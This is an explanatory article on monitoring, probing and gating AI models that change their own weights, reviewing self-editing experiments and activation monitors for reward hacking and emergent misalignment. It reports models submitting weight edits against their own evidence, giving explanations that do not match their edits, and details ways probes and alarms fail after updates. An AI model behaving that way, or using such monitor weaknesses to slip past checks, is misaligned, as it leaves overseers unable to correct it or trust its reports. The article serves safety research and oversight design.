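# Monitoring and auditing a model that updates its own weights

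## Background: models that go on learning, and how they are watched

Monitoring and auditing a self-updating model means checking an AI model for harmful behaviour, or internal signs of such behaviour, while its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are still changing. Developers usually train a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text, then stop the training, test the result and release it. Some models continue to change after release. Developers retrain them on fresh data, and in some research systems the model updates its own weights. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) comments on one such system, by Jiajun Fan and colleagues. A test of any of these models applies to the version tested and may not apply to the next one.

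### Weights, activations and checkpoints

A neural network consists of layers of simple computing units, each of which passes numbers to the next layer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes a *weight* as the strength of one connection between two units. *Teaching AI to learn*, by the news outlet Transformer, explains that the weights start out random and training adjusts them until the network produces useful output. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* reports that today's leading language models have more than a trillion parameters, which are essentially weights.

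A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and computes a vector, or list of numbers, for each token at every layer. Each of these vectors is called an *activation*. Suppose a single unit receives the numbers 3 and 1 over connections with weights 0.5 and −1. Its output is 3 × 0.5 + 1 × (−1) = 0.5. If training moves the second weight to −0.5, the same input gives 1.0. Real layers do this with thousands of numbers at once and add some further operations, but a change to the weights can still change the activations when the text stays the same.

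A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the weights at one moment of training. Developers keep checkpoints to compare versions and to go back to an earlier one if something goes wrong.

### How training changes the weights

Developers first pre-train a model on an enormous body of text, which takes weeks or months. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies the texts. At each point in a text, the training program looks up the probability the model gave the correct next token, calculates which way to move each weight to raise that probability, and moves the weights a small step in that direction.

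In *reinforcement learning* the model writes its own responses, something else scores them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) contrasts the two methods by their unit of work: supervised fine-tuning operates token by token, while reinforcement learning from human feedback tunes whole responses. The mathematics is closer than this suggests. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) shows that in the simplest setting both use the same gradient (the list of directions in which the weights should move), except that reinforcement learning multiplies it by the reward:

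- supervised: Δθ ∝ ∇ log p(y | x)
- reinforcement: Δθ ∝ R(y) · ∇ log p(y | x)

Here θ stands for the weights, x for the prompt, y for the response and R(y) for its reward. A reward of 2 changes the weights twice as much as a reward of 1 would for the same response. A reward of zero leaves the weights unchanged, and a negative reward changes them to make the response less likely.

The reward may come from an automatic check, as with mathematics or code, or from a second model that imitates human ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cautions that the second kind of reward is at best a proxy for what people want, so training can optimize it too far. A developer can inspect a supervised data set before training starts, but not the responses used in reinforcement learning, because the model generates them during training.

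Many experiments on changing models use a cheaper method, *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation). It leaves each original weight matrix W as it is and trains a small correction beside it:

W′ = W + (α / r) · B · A

If W is a d × d matrix, B is d × r and A is r × d, where the rank r is a small number. The factor α scales the correction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical example: with d = 4,096 and r = 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers per layer, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. The update is also easy to undo, since removing B · A restores W exactly.

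A small correction to a model's weights can still change its behaviour a lot. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reviews earlier comparisons, in one of which LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, while training 10,000 times fewer numbers. It fell short in others, for example by an average of 1.96 points over more than 100 tasks on the much smaller T5-base. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide based on Thinking Machines Lab's work, reports that LoRA matches full fine-tuning with about 67% of the compute when the user configures it correctly. Another finding reviewed in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* probably matters more for monitoring. On Llama-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, full fine-tuning moved the weights in many more independent directions than LoRA typically does. Accounting for 90% of the variance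 in that change took 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA correction. Working after a LoRA update is therefore a narrower test of a monitor than working after full fine-tuning.

### Why tests assume a frozen model

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the standard sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Because the weights are frozen, evaluators test the same model that people use, so the test results apply to the product. Freezing also keeps costs manageable, since a developer can spend weeks on expensive tests if the result will hold until the next release. Customers benefit as well. In an interview that IBM published, the company's Gabe Goodhart said, "Modern AI relies on static weights to build trust".

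The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which test results before release do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk afterwards. This gap affects even frozen models. Further training adds another problem, because the model in use is no longer the one that was tested. New training can overwrite what earlier training put in place, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting, and the Oxford initiative points out that the weights behind a model's refusals are not separated from those behind its skills. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* argues on theoretical grounds that good answers to a fixed set of questions cannot guarantee good behaviour after an update.

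A system can appear to learn without changing its weights. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, distinguishes three levels: a system may adapt within a single conversation, keep notes in an external store that it consults later, or modify its own parameters. A chatbot that recalls a user's name is normally using a stored note, which its operator can delete. The paper uses "continual learning" to mean automatic adaptation, excluding one-off fine-tuning and new releases. This distinction doesn't matter for probes, because any change to the weights may change the activations they read.

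The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that developers often keep released systems up to date through successive rounds of continual fine-tuning. But in January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative judged that the most advanced models did not yet learn from live users at scale.

### Hooks, probes and thresholds

An engineer can read a model's activations with a *hook*, which is code attached to a layer that copies out the layer's activations each time the model runs. The documentation page *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook* specifies that PyTorch, a widely used neural-network library, calls such a hook every time a layer has computed its output. If the hook returns a value, that value replaces the output, so a hook meant only for observation should return nothing.

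A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, that turns the activations into a score for one property. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how Google DeepMind fits them. The researchers collect prompts with known labels, run them through the model, store the activations at a layer near the middle, and search for the probe settings that best separate the two labels. The simplest version of such a probe calculates

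score = σ( average over tokens of w · x + b )

where x is the activation for one token, w is a fitted list of numbers of the same length, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If, for a one-token text, x = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (0.8, 0.1, −0.4) and b = 0, then w · x = 1.6 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 1.3, and the score is 0.79.

Suppose now that a probe for requests to help with cyberattacks gives these scores to ten prompts (the numbers are invented):

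| Prompt | In truth | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Write a program that steals saved passwords | harmful | 0.92 |
| Find a way into this hospital's server | harmful | 0.81 |
| Explain how a famous computer worm spread | harmless | 0.70 |
| Help this ransomware get past virus scanners | harmful | 0.64 |
| Check my own server for weak passwords | harmless | 0.42 |
| Copy my bank's login page so that customers fall for it | harmful | 0.35 |
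| Fix the error in this login form | harmless | 0.35 |
| Sort a list of names | harmless | 0.20 |
| Summarise this meeting | harmless | 0.12 |
| Suggest a recipe for lentils | harmless | 0.05 |

The probe raises an alarm when a prompt's score reaches the *threshold*. With a threshold of 0.60, the probe catches three of the four harmful prompts but also flags the harmless question about the worm. The *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless prompts that raise an alarm, is then 1 in 6, or 17%. Lowering the threshold to 0.30 catches all four harmful prompts but flags three of the six harmless ones. At 0.75, the probe raises no false alarms but misses two of the four harmful prompts.

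*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the probe ranks cases, independent of any threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with a tie counting as half. The table has 4 harmful prompts and 6 harmless ones, which makes 24 pairs. From the highest-scoring to the lowest, the harmful prompts score above 6, 6, 5 and 3 of the harmless ones, and the last also ties with one. The total is 20.5 out of 24, or 0.85. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

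A probe with a good AUROC can still fail as an alarm. If an update to the model halved every score in the table, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, but no prompt would reach 0.60 and the probe would never fire. This is one simple way a probe can become outdated. More generally, *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) describes such monitors as tied to the representation geometry of a specific checkpoint.

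Something similar can happen without any update. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) fitted probes to a fixed open model with 7 billion weights that was using software tools. The probes were meant to predict when the model would carry out instructions that an attacker had planted in a tool's output. One probe reached an AUROC of 0.922, but at the threshold chosen beforehand for a 5% false-alarm rate, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the model carried out the attack at least once in ten attempts. Other probes, with thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms, had false-alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases. Gao had required at least 40 positive cases and so labels the evidence insufficient. That is a fair caution about the exact figures, but the gap between how well a probe ranks cases and how well it works as an alarm is still hard to dismiss.

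Two of Gao's calculations bear on any monitor that runs continuously. A monitor with a 5% false-positive rate per check has a 40% chance of raising at least one false alarm over ten independent checks of the same harmless task, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40. To certify with 95% confidence that a threshold keeps false alarms to 5%, a tester needs at least 59 independent harmless cases, far more than the six prompts in the table. The certificate depends on the scores in use following the same distribution as those in the calibration set, so a model whose activations have shifted may need a fresh set of cases.

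### Monitoring, auditing and gating

*Monitoring* runs all the time, so it has to use little compute. Probes suit it because they reuse activations the model has already computed while answering. Kramár and colleagues report that their best probes performed about as well as a separate language model reading the same prompts, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing the uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to the language model lowered the error rate further, although the error bars are wide. Google has put such probes into user-facing versions of Gemini. However, they are designed to detect misuse by users, and the researchers did not test them on a model whose weights were changing. They found that even with fixed weights, existing probe designs trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones.

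An *alignment audit* is a structured investigation of one version of a model for harmful or hidden tendencies. It combines questioning by experts, large sets of tests and sometimes inspection of the model's internals. Audits are expensive, so they are done only occasionally. If an audit takes a week and the model accepts an update every hour, the model will have changed 168 times by the time the auditors report. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider testing after every adaptation step ideal, but infeasible where adaptation is frequent and differs from user to user. The Oxford initiative hopes that checks on a model's internal mechanisms could one day run on every batch of updates, but acknowledges that the tools do not exist yet.

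Monitoring and auditing provide evidence about an update, but a separate rule, called a *gate*, turns test and audit results into a decision to accept, hold or reject it. For example, a gate might reject an update if the model now complies with more than 2% of a fixed set of harmful requests, and hold it if a probe's average score has moved by more than a set amount. A monitor's alarm doesn't stop an update unless someone has decided beforehand what follows from it, though it is easy to mistake a monitor for a gate because an alarm feels like an intervention. A strict gate can also fail if it depends on a probe that no longer works.

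### The basic loop

Put together, these activities form a loop that a developer can run for each update:

1. Someone proposes an update. It may be a batch of training data, a finished LoRA correction or a direct edit to the weights, and the proposer may be the developer or the model itself.
2. The developer saves a checkpoint and applies the update to a copy. Users stay on the old version.
3. Hooks copy out the activations of the updated model on a fixed set of prompts. The developer compares them, and the probe scores, with those of a *reference model*, a fixed earlier version.
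4. The developer tests how the copy behaves, and orders an audit if the change is large or the readings look odd.
5. The gate gives its verdict. An accepted copy goes into service, while a held copy waits for more evidence. A *rollback* returns to an earlier checkpoint and discards the training done since, including any harmless improvements.

Step 2 is especially important here because it leaves time between the proposal and its use. A system that learns while it talks to users has no such interval. Its operator can still monitor it and roll it back, but some users will have used each new version before it is checked. One remedy the Oxford initiative lists is a drift bound, where the operator measures how far the model has moved from its tested state, and a new evaluation starts automatically if it has moved too far. Someone would still have to choose the measure and the limit, and if each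 user's copy learns separately, the operator has to measure each copy.

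## Models that already change their own weights

A *self-update* is a change to a model's weights whose content the model itself chose. Two kinds of system make self-updates. In one, the model writes training texts, and an ordinary fine-tuning program turns them into a weight change. In the other, the model writes the new weight values directly, usually through a short program that overwrites part of a weight matrix. In a related arrangement, a developer keeps retraining a released model on data from its use. The model writes the responses, but users' reactions and the developer's choices determine which responses the next version will favour, so the model chooses only part of the update's content.

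These arrangements differ in what a developer can inspect in advance. A developer can read the training texts a model writes for itself, but can't tell from them exactly how the weights will change. When the model writes an edit to its own weights, the developer can see exactly which weights will change, but not how the edit will affect the model's behaviour. There may be too much data from users for anyone to read. The experiments below use open models with between 0.8 and 27 billion weights, and three of the four self-updating systems have a single goal, higher accuracy in mathematics.

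### Writing the training data: SEAL

Researchers had trained language models on the models' own outputs for some years before Zweiger, Pari and colleagues presented SEAL in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025). They added a reward for writing training data that improves the model's performance. They call this data a *self-edit*, and it can also include training settings, such as how much to change the weights at each step.

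In the main experiment, an open model with 7 billion weights (Qwen2.5-7B) had to absorb facts from short passages. The loop runs as follows:

1. The software shows the model a passage and asks for several implications of its content. The model writes five such lists, each of them a separate self-edit.
2. The software fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each self-edit, using a LoRA correction.
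3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing the passage.
4. The self-edit behind the most improved copy earns a reward of 1, and the others earn 0.
5. After a batch of 50 passages, the software fine-tunes the model on the rewarded self-edits, which makes it more likely to write texts of that kind. The next batch starts from the updated model.

Step 5 applies the reinforcement-learning rule from the previous section to the self-edit instead of the response. Suppose the model answers 4 of 10 questions correctly before any update, and the five copies answer 5, 3, 7, 4 and 6 correctly. Only the third self-edit earns a reward, so it is the only one that affects the weights.

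The loop therefore produces both temporary and lasting weight changes. After each episode, SEAL discards the copies from step 2, as Zhang and Li point out in *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026). The change in step 5 lasts, and it affects how the model writes training data for itself.

Without the passage in its prompt, the unmodified model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Fine-tuning on the passage alone raised this to only 33.5%, while adding implications the model wrote itself raised it to 39.7%. Two rounds of reinforcement learning brought accuracy to 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% reached with implications written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. Reinforcement learning helped less when the model was trained on 200 passages at once, adding 2.8 points (from 41.0% to 43.8%) instead of 7.3.

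A second experiment used a model with 1 billion weights on visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark. Each self-edit was a choice of ready-made tools, such as one that rotates the example grids to produce more training data. The share of self-edits that led to a correct answer rose from 20% to 72.5% (29 of 40 attempts). This is weaker evidence than the percentages suggest, because the test used only eight puzzles, which the researchers had selected because the model could solve them with the right settings.

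Zweiger and colleagues also let the updates accumulate. Each new passage triggered another self-edit, and after every update they retested the model on all the earlier passages. Accuracy on those passages gradually declined, though it did not collapse. The reward doesn't reflect such losses because it depends only on questions about the current passage. A self-edit that taught the facts but also weakened the model's refusals would therefore earn the same reward as one that only taught the facts. The researchers suggest penalizing losses on earlier tasks. A developer could penalize unsafe answers in the same way, but every extra test would lengthen a process that is already slow. Evaluating one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds, so a single round of 250 takes two to three hours if they run one after another.

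### Rewriting the weights directly

Fan and colleagues removed the training program. They gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, access to its own weights through a Python session and asked it to get better at competition mathematics. The session blocks gradients and optimizers, so the model has to write every new value, or a formula for it, in code. It can read its graded answers to 256 practice problems, copy out its activations, and request up to 20 runs of the edited weights. In a *paired test*, the edited and unedited versions answer the same problems with the same random seeds, which makes their scores easier to compare. The edits apply only to a copy, so the weights that run the session stay fixed.

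In a first set of sessions, nothing except the model's own decision determined whether an edit went forward. The best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 58.3%. In a second set, the researchers' software tested the finished edit once on 256 reserved practice problems and showed the model the result. The model then replied with a decision to submit or withdraw. These are the first eight sessions of that kind:

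| Session | Change on the reserved problems (points) | Model's decision | Accuracy on the 490 unseen problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.5 | submitted | 57.8% |
| 2 | +6.6 | submitted | 61.3% |
| 3 | no edit left to test | withdrew | – |
| 4 | no edit left to test | withdrew | – |
| 5 | +0.2 | withdrew | – |
| 6 | +0.2 | withdrew | – |
| 7 | no edit left to test | withdrew | – |
| 8 | +2.5 | submitted | 63.8% |

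The gains in sessions 2 and 8 are too large to be explained by chance, but the gain in session 1 could be, since its 95% interval runs from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of 1.9. Yet the edits from sessions 1 and 8 both scored +2.5 on the check, with a standard error of 1.2. The check cut answers off at 4,096 tokens, whereas the final evaluation allowed 16,384, which may explain part of the mismatch. The check could filter out useless edits but could not distinguish a small improvement from a large one.

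Fan and colleagues emphasize that the accuracy of the model in use only rises over the eight sessions. But each session starts from the original weights and differs from the others only in its random seed, so the model isn't building on its own progress. Three independent results come out in ascending order by chance one time in six. The rule also compares each edit with the original model, not with the version in use. If the same three edits had arrived in the opposite order, all of them would still have passed, and the accuracy of the model in use would have fallen from 63.8% to 61.3% and then to 57.8%.

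The successful edits were simple. In session 8, the model added 0.5 to one set of parameters in each of 48 layers, which made those layers retain earlier text for less time. The share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6% to 26.1%, so much of the improvement probably came from the model finishing more answers rather than from better mathematics.

Smaller models in the same family did badly when the decision was theirs alone. The 9-billion-weight model mostly added random noise to its weights. It tested the changes only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not reveal a loss. It concluded that the changes "made things worse or had no effect", but submitted an edit anyway. Its accuracy on 200 unseen problems fell from 47.5% to 0%. The 4-billion-weight model ran 17 paired tests, and the edited version solved nothing in any of them. It kept adding edits anyway, changing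 up to 240 weight tensors (matrices or vectors of weights) before withdrawing all the edits. The smallest model, with 2 billion weights, made no edit.

The later check might not have stopped the 9B model from submitting its edit. That model already had evidence against the edit and submitted it anyway, and the second set of sessions still lets the model make the final decision. A gate that rejected any edit with a negative score would have blocked it without relying on the model's judgement. Even a correct judgement can fail to take effect. In the 27B model's first session, its last message contained code to remove its edit, but the software did not run code in the last message. The edit stayed on disk, and the researchers counted the session as a withdrawal because the model had stated that decision. In a deployed system, the rejected edit could have gone into service.

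In another experiment, the researchers overwrote eight rows of one weight matrix in a copy of the 27B model with noise, after which the copy solved no problems. Told only that some values were corrupt, the model found the damaged matrix and capped its extreme values, but also capped those of 19 undamaged matrices. Accuracy on 200 problems recovered to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. When the researchers applied only the change to the damaged matrix, accuracy recovered to 55.0%. In both cases, none of the values in the damaged rows matched the originals. A model can therefore regain most of its accuracy with different weights, so a recovered test score is no evidence that an old probe will work again.

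In the first set of sessions, nothing prevented the model's code from reading other files on the machine. The researchers later checked all 573 code runs and found none that opened a weight file or an unseen problem. For the second set, they blocked access to those files.

They measure accuracy on mathematics and image tasks and how often answers run out of tokens, but they do not test for harmful behaviour. In their conclusion, however, they call for every self-made model to be evaluated "for safety as well as for the task", and for a person to confirm the model before anyone uses it.

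### Hiding the acceptance test

Zhang and Li took the decision away from the model. Their system, SelfWrite, also lets a 27-billion-weight model (Qwen3.8-27B) write edits without any training program, but the edits accumulate: once the software merges an edit, the changed model writes the next one. Each generation has four steps:

1. The current model answers 500 fresh maths problems four times each.
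2. In eight separate sessions, the model studies its right and wrong answers and writes a program that produces one edit.
3. The software tests each edit on a fixed set of 500 other problems, which the model can never read.
4. The software merges the edit with the largest gain, provided the gain is above zero. If no edit has a positive gain, the model stays as it is.

A model's score on a hidden problem is the share of its four answers that are correct. The gain is the edited model's score minus the current model's, averaged over the hidden problems. Later generations receive the number of hidden problems that earlier edits fixed or broke, and those problems' ID numbers, but not the questions or answers.

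Accuracy on the hidden set rose from 73.95% to 76.45% over five generations. The four accepted edits added 1.20, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.70 points, and the fifth generation produced no accepted edit. The hidden set has 500 problems with four answers each, or 2,000 answers in total, so the third edit was accepted for two additional correct answers. The rule doesn't require statistical significance. Taking the best of eight noisy scores also tends to pick edits that scored well by chance. If eight edits had no real effect, and each was independently and equally likely to raise or lower measured accuracy slightly, the chance that at least one would pass is 255 in 256.

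Accuracy on a separate test set rose from 76.30% to 77.75%, a little over half the gain on the hidden set. This is a better estimate of progress because neither the model nor the acceptance rule had used the test problems. Selection of lucky scores on the hidden set could explain the gap, as could differences between the two sets.

SelfWrite has two further safeguards. It limits the size of edits by allowing each correction to a weight matrix a rank of at most 64 and an overall magnitude of at most 10% of the matrix's own. It also stores every accepted edit, both as the program that built it and as the resulting low-rank correction, so a person can read or reverse it later. Subtracting the correction may not restore the old weights exactly, because merging rounds the new weights to a 16-bit format. Keeping the earlier checkpoint avoids this problem.

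These are advantages over letting the model judge itself. But the hidden test contains only mathematics, so hiding it protects only the model's mathematical ability. An edit that produced two more correct answers would pass even if it also made the model more willing to help with a cyberattack. The cap on size offers less protection than it may seem, since other experiments have found that changing a handful of numbers can greatly alter a model's results.

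### Edits the model cannot explain

*Self-WSP* (Ling, Zhong et al., 2026) reports the clearest examples. WSP stands for weight-space programming, which means editing a network's weights as if they were code. The model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, has only 0.8 billion weights. In one successful run it changed just 16 numbers, and its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, rose from 7.0% to 24.2%. The best results were 32.2% on MATH500 and 62.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems on which the original model scored 11.8%.

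These figures come from the best runs. To see what an ordinary run achieves, the researchers chose six runs per test in advance, all from the better of their two set-ups, and reported them all regardless of the results. These runs gained an average of 24.7 points on GSM8K and 7.7 on MATH500.

Large gains were possible because the original model got stuck repeating itself and failed to finish its answer on about 90% of questions. Almost any change that broke the repetition would raise its score. We can therefore learn less from the experiment about larger models, which are less likely to have a single fault that lowers their accuracy so much.

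The model edited weights poorly by most measures. It made 11,580 proposals, of which 69% were invalid, mostly because they repeated an earlier edit or rescaled a whole tensor, which the instructions forbade. The software kept 12% of the valid ones, or roughly 430 edits. The model seems to have picked whichever weight tensors were listed first, since the first layer received 62% of the valid edits when the list followed the order of the layers, but only 2.9% when the order was random.

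To decide whether to keep an edit, the software compared the edited and current models on two batches of practice questions. In the first set-up, each batch had 32 questions, and an edit passed if it gained at least one correct answer overall without doing worse on either batch. An edit with no real effect on accuracy would pass by luck somewhat more than a quarter of the time, because it has slightly more than an even chance of at least matching the current model on each batch. In this set-up, more than 40% of the rounds that kept an edit lowered accuracy on separate validation questions. A second set-up used 128 questions per batch and required a gain of three answers. On the harder problems, a third of the rounds that kept an edit still made the model worse.

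The model also wrote an explanation for each edit, but these were often useless. In its most successful single proposal, it multiplied one tensor by −1.979, which it had read was the average value of another tensor. It claimed that this would undo an accidental multiplication by the same number. Undoing that would have required division, but the edit still helped raise GSM8K accuracy to 61.0%. The entire explanation for another edit was "The cost of one chair is $11", which the model had copied from an answer to a practice question. A reviewer who read only the explanations would have learned almost nothing about what the edits did. Larger models may explain their edits better, but a reviewer would need to test that before relying on it.

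When a random-number generator replaced the model and made the same number of attempts, its edits did about as well on GSM8K (32.8% against the model's 31.9%). On MATH500, the random edits produced no improvement, while the model reached 17.3%. So the model's proposals were better than chance on one test, but the procedure that selected among them accounted for much of the improvement. Ling and colleagues acknowledge this. They also warn in their ethics statement that self-editing may introduce behaviours a maths benchmark does not measure, and their own acceptance rule checks only whether answers are correct.

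Ling and colleagues' work follows an experiment by Rikiya Takehi and colleagues in which GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, edited the same 0.8-billion-weight model. As Ling and colleagues recount it, GPT-6 Astra traced the small model's failures to a single direction in two layers. Removing that direction changed 0.016% of the weights and raised MATH500 accuracy from 7.9% to 48.1%. Unlike the small model, GPT-6 Astra could analyse the weights freely in Python, and it checked its edits only on practice questions. This was not a self-update, because one model edited another. The distinction matters less for monitoring than it might seem, since a probe on the small model would have to work with the same altered weights either way. However, a developer may need to monitor the model that writes the changes as well as the one that receives them.

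GPT-6 Astra could not improve another small model, Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeats itself. This fits the view that the easy gains come from fixing repetition. Ling and colleagues tested the simpler of GPT-6 Astra's two published edits, which sets 256 columns of a matrix to zero, and found that it did no better than the best of several hundred random edits.

### Retraining on data from use

The systems described so far all depend on known correct answers. A developer who retrains a released model on data from its use lacks these for most requests, but can use people's reactions instead. In each round, the developer collects the model's responses and signs of approval or disapproval, trains the model to make the approved kind of response more likely, and releases the updated model, which then produces the responses for the next round.

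A hypothetical code-completion tool scores a suggestion 1 if the programmer accepts it, −1 if the programmer dismisses it, and 0 if the tool stays silent. A suggestion with a 60% chance of acceptance scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, so training favours showing it. One with a 40% chance averages −0.2, so training favours silence. If a dismissal scored −0.25 instead, the second suggestion would average 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25, and the tool would learn to show it. By choosing the penalty, the developer controls how readily the tool makes suggestions without writing any of them.

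Acceptance is also a task measure, but it is weaker than a maths answer key in one respect, because a suggestion with a security flaw still earns a reward of 1 if the programmer doesn't notice the flaw. If many programmers miss the same kind of flaw, each round of training makes it more common while the acceptance rate holds steady or improves. A developer who released new versions whenever the acceptance rate rose would need a separate test for insecure code to catch this.

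Such tests are harder to fit in when updates come quickly. Zweiger and colleagues warn that results collected with an earlier version of a model can become stale and misleading for the current one, so they collected every reward with the current model. A developer who does the same with user data has to give each new version to users before training the next, so any time spent auditing a version delays the data for its successor. The developer could first test each version on a small share of users, which would limit the harm from a bad update.

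## Reading a model's activations while it trains

Auditing every version of a model can delay the next one, but reading its activations on a fixed set of prompts is much quicker. A developer can read them every few training steps and keep the slower tests for checkpoints where the activations look worrying. The hook that records the activations works as it does on a finished model. Because the developer is comparing many versions of one model, everything except the weights should stay the same between readings.

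### Where to attach the hook

For Gemini, Kramár and colleagues chose a layer near the middle. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) chose the layer by experiment for four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They took a direction in activation space that stands for a trait such as harmlessness, added it to the activations at several candidate layers, and measured how much the model's answers changed. If the answers change a lot, the activations at that layer help determine behaviour, so it is a sensible layer to read. They chose layer 14 for LLaMA and Mistral, 16 for Qwen and 21 for Gemma. When they later tried other layers, the monitors for LLaMA and Gemma performed about as well, but those for Mistral and Qwen got noticeably worse. A developer should therefore test the layer for each model.

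Developers also have to choose which tokens the hook reads. Nghiem and colleagues read the last token of the prompt. This takes little compute because the model doesn't have to generate text, and the reading doesn't depend on which answer the model gives. But it misses anything that develops during the answer. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, instead read every token of the model's written reasoning to look for *reward hacking*, which means earning reward without doing the intended task. In Llama 3.1-8B the signal was high at the start of the reasoning and then faded, while in Qwen2.5-7B it grew towards the end. A hook that read only the first few dozen tokens would therefore work for Llama but miss much of the signal in Qwen.

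### Which prompts to use, and how often

Reading activations on the training data takes the least extra compute, since the model computes them anyway. But each batch contains different texts, so a shift in the average may come from the texts rather than the weights. Reinforcement learning makes this worse, because the responses change as the model learns. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, used reinforcement learning to train models to write code. They read activations on a fixed set of programming problems, each with a candidate solution already attached. Otherwise, their probe might have detected only which trick the model was using at the time.

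Using the same prompts each time makes the versions comparable, but those prompts cover few of the inputs a model could receive. Nghiem and colleagues use 115 neutral prompts: 25 each on technical, ethical, emotional and casual subjects, and 15 that put pressure on the model, for example by demanding that it agree. If a model misbehaved only when a prompt contained a certain phrase, it could look normal on all 115. A developer could also record activations on the training data and inspect any batch that gives an odd reading.

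Nghiem and colleagues read the activations every 10 training steps, which gave 13 readings per run including the one before training. That interval suited LoRA, where the activations kept moving for about 60 steps. When the researchers fine-tuned all the weights, most of the movement happened by step 10, so the first reading during training came too late to follow it. A direct edit to the weights, like those in Fan and colleagues' sessions, has no intermediate steps, so the developer can only compare the model before and after.

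### Combining the scores

A probe that reads every token produces thousands of scores, and how a developer combines them can matter more than the probe. In an invented example, ten consecutive tokens in a prompt of 1,000 score +5, the rest score −1, and an alarm goes off when the combined score exceeds 0. Averaging all the scores gives (10 × 5 − 990) / 1,000 = −0.94, which doesn't trigger the alarm. Taking the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens gives +5, which triggers it.

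Kramár and colleagues found the same problem at full scale. Their simple averaging probe missed 99% of the attacks they had placed in very long stretches of harmless code. Using the highest-scoring tokens instead can cause false alarms, because a long text offers many chances for a harmless token to score high. One probe of this kind missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts. Their preferred design computes weighted averages over ten-token windows and takes the highest. It missed 3.0% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts. They had trained it only on short prompts, and training a probe on long ones cost 22 times as much.

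A training-time monitor often also averages over prompts. If an update moves the activations by 10 units on one of 115 prompts and leaves the others alone, the average moves by less than 0.1. Averaging therefore works well for detecting changes that affect the model broadly. Storing the score for each prompt takes little space and would let a developer look for outliers.

The threshold should probably also allow more false alarms during training, in return for fewer misses. Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary, unrelated requests as ten times worse than a missed attack, because attacks are rare and a product receives a huge number of requests. A training run, by contrast, has perhaps a few dozen checkpoints, and a false alarm may require only one extra round of tests.

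### Measuring movement along trait directions

Nghiem and colleagues built a monitor to catch *emergent misalignment*, broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task. For example, a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice may also recommend dangerous actions in conversations unrelated to medicine.

The monitor uses seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and confidence. For each trait, the researchers wrote five instructions that tell the model to show it and five that tell it to do the opposite. They combined every instruction with the same 30 questions, which gives 150 activations on each side. The trait direction is the difference between the two averages, divided by its own length:

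d = (h⁺ − h⁻) / ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖

Here h⁺ is the average activation under instructions that encourage the trait, and h⁻ is the average under the opposite instructions. The division gives every direction a length of 1, so a trait doesn't get more weight just because its two sets of instructions produced very different activations.

The researchers compute the seven directions once, from the model before fine-tuning, and then keep them fixed. At checkpoint k, they average the activations over the 115 neutral prompts to get hₖ. They project this average onto each direction and subtract the value from before training:

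Δsₖ = hₖ · d − h₀ · d

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the average activation is (5, 6) under the harmless instructions and (2, 2) under the opposite ones. The difference is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the harmlessness direction is (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the same procedure gives (0.8, −0.6) for power-seeking. The readings on the neutral prompts might then be:

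| | Average activation | Harmlessness | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (2, 5) | 5.2 | −1.4 |
| Step 40 | (1, 3) | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| Change | (−1, −2) | −2.2 | +0.4 |

The starting values of 5.2 and −1.4 mean little by themselves, but the changes show that training has moved the model away from harmlessness and slightly towards power-seeking. Activations in some models are about 80 times as long as in others, so Nghiem and colleagues also divide each change by the length of the starting activation. Here that length is about 5.39, so the changes become −0.41 and +0.07.

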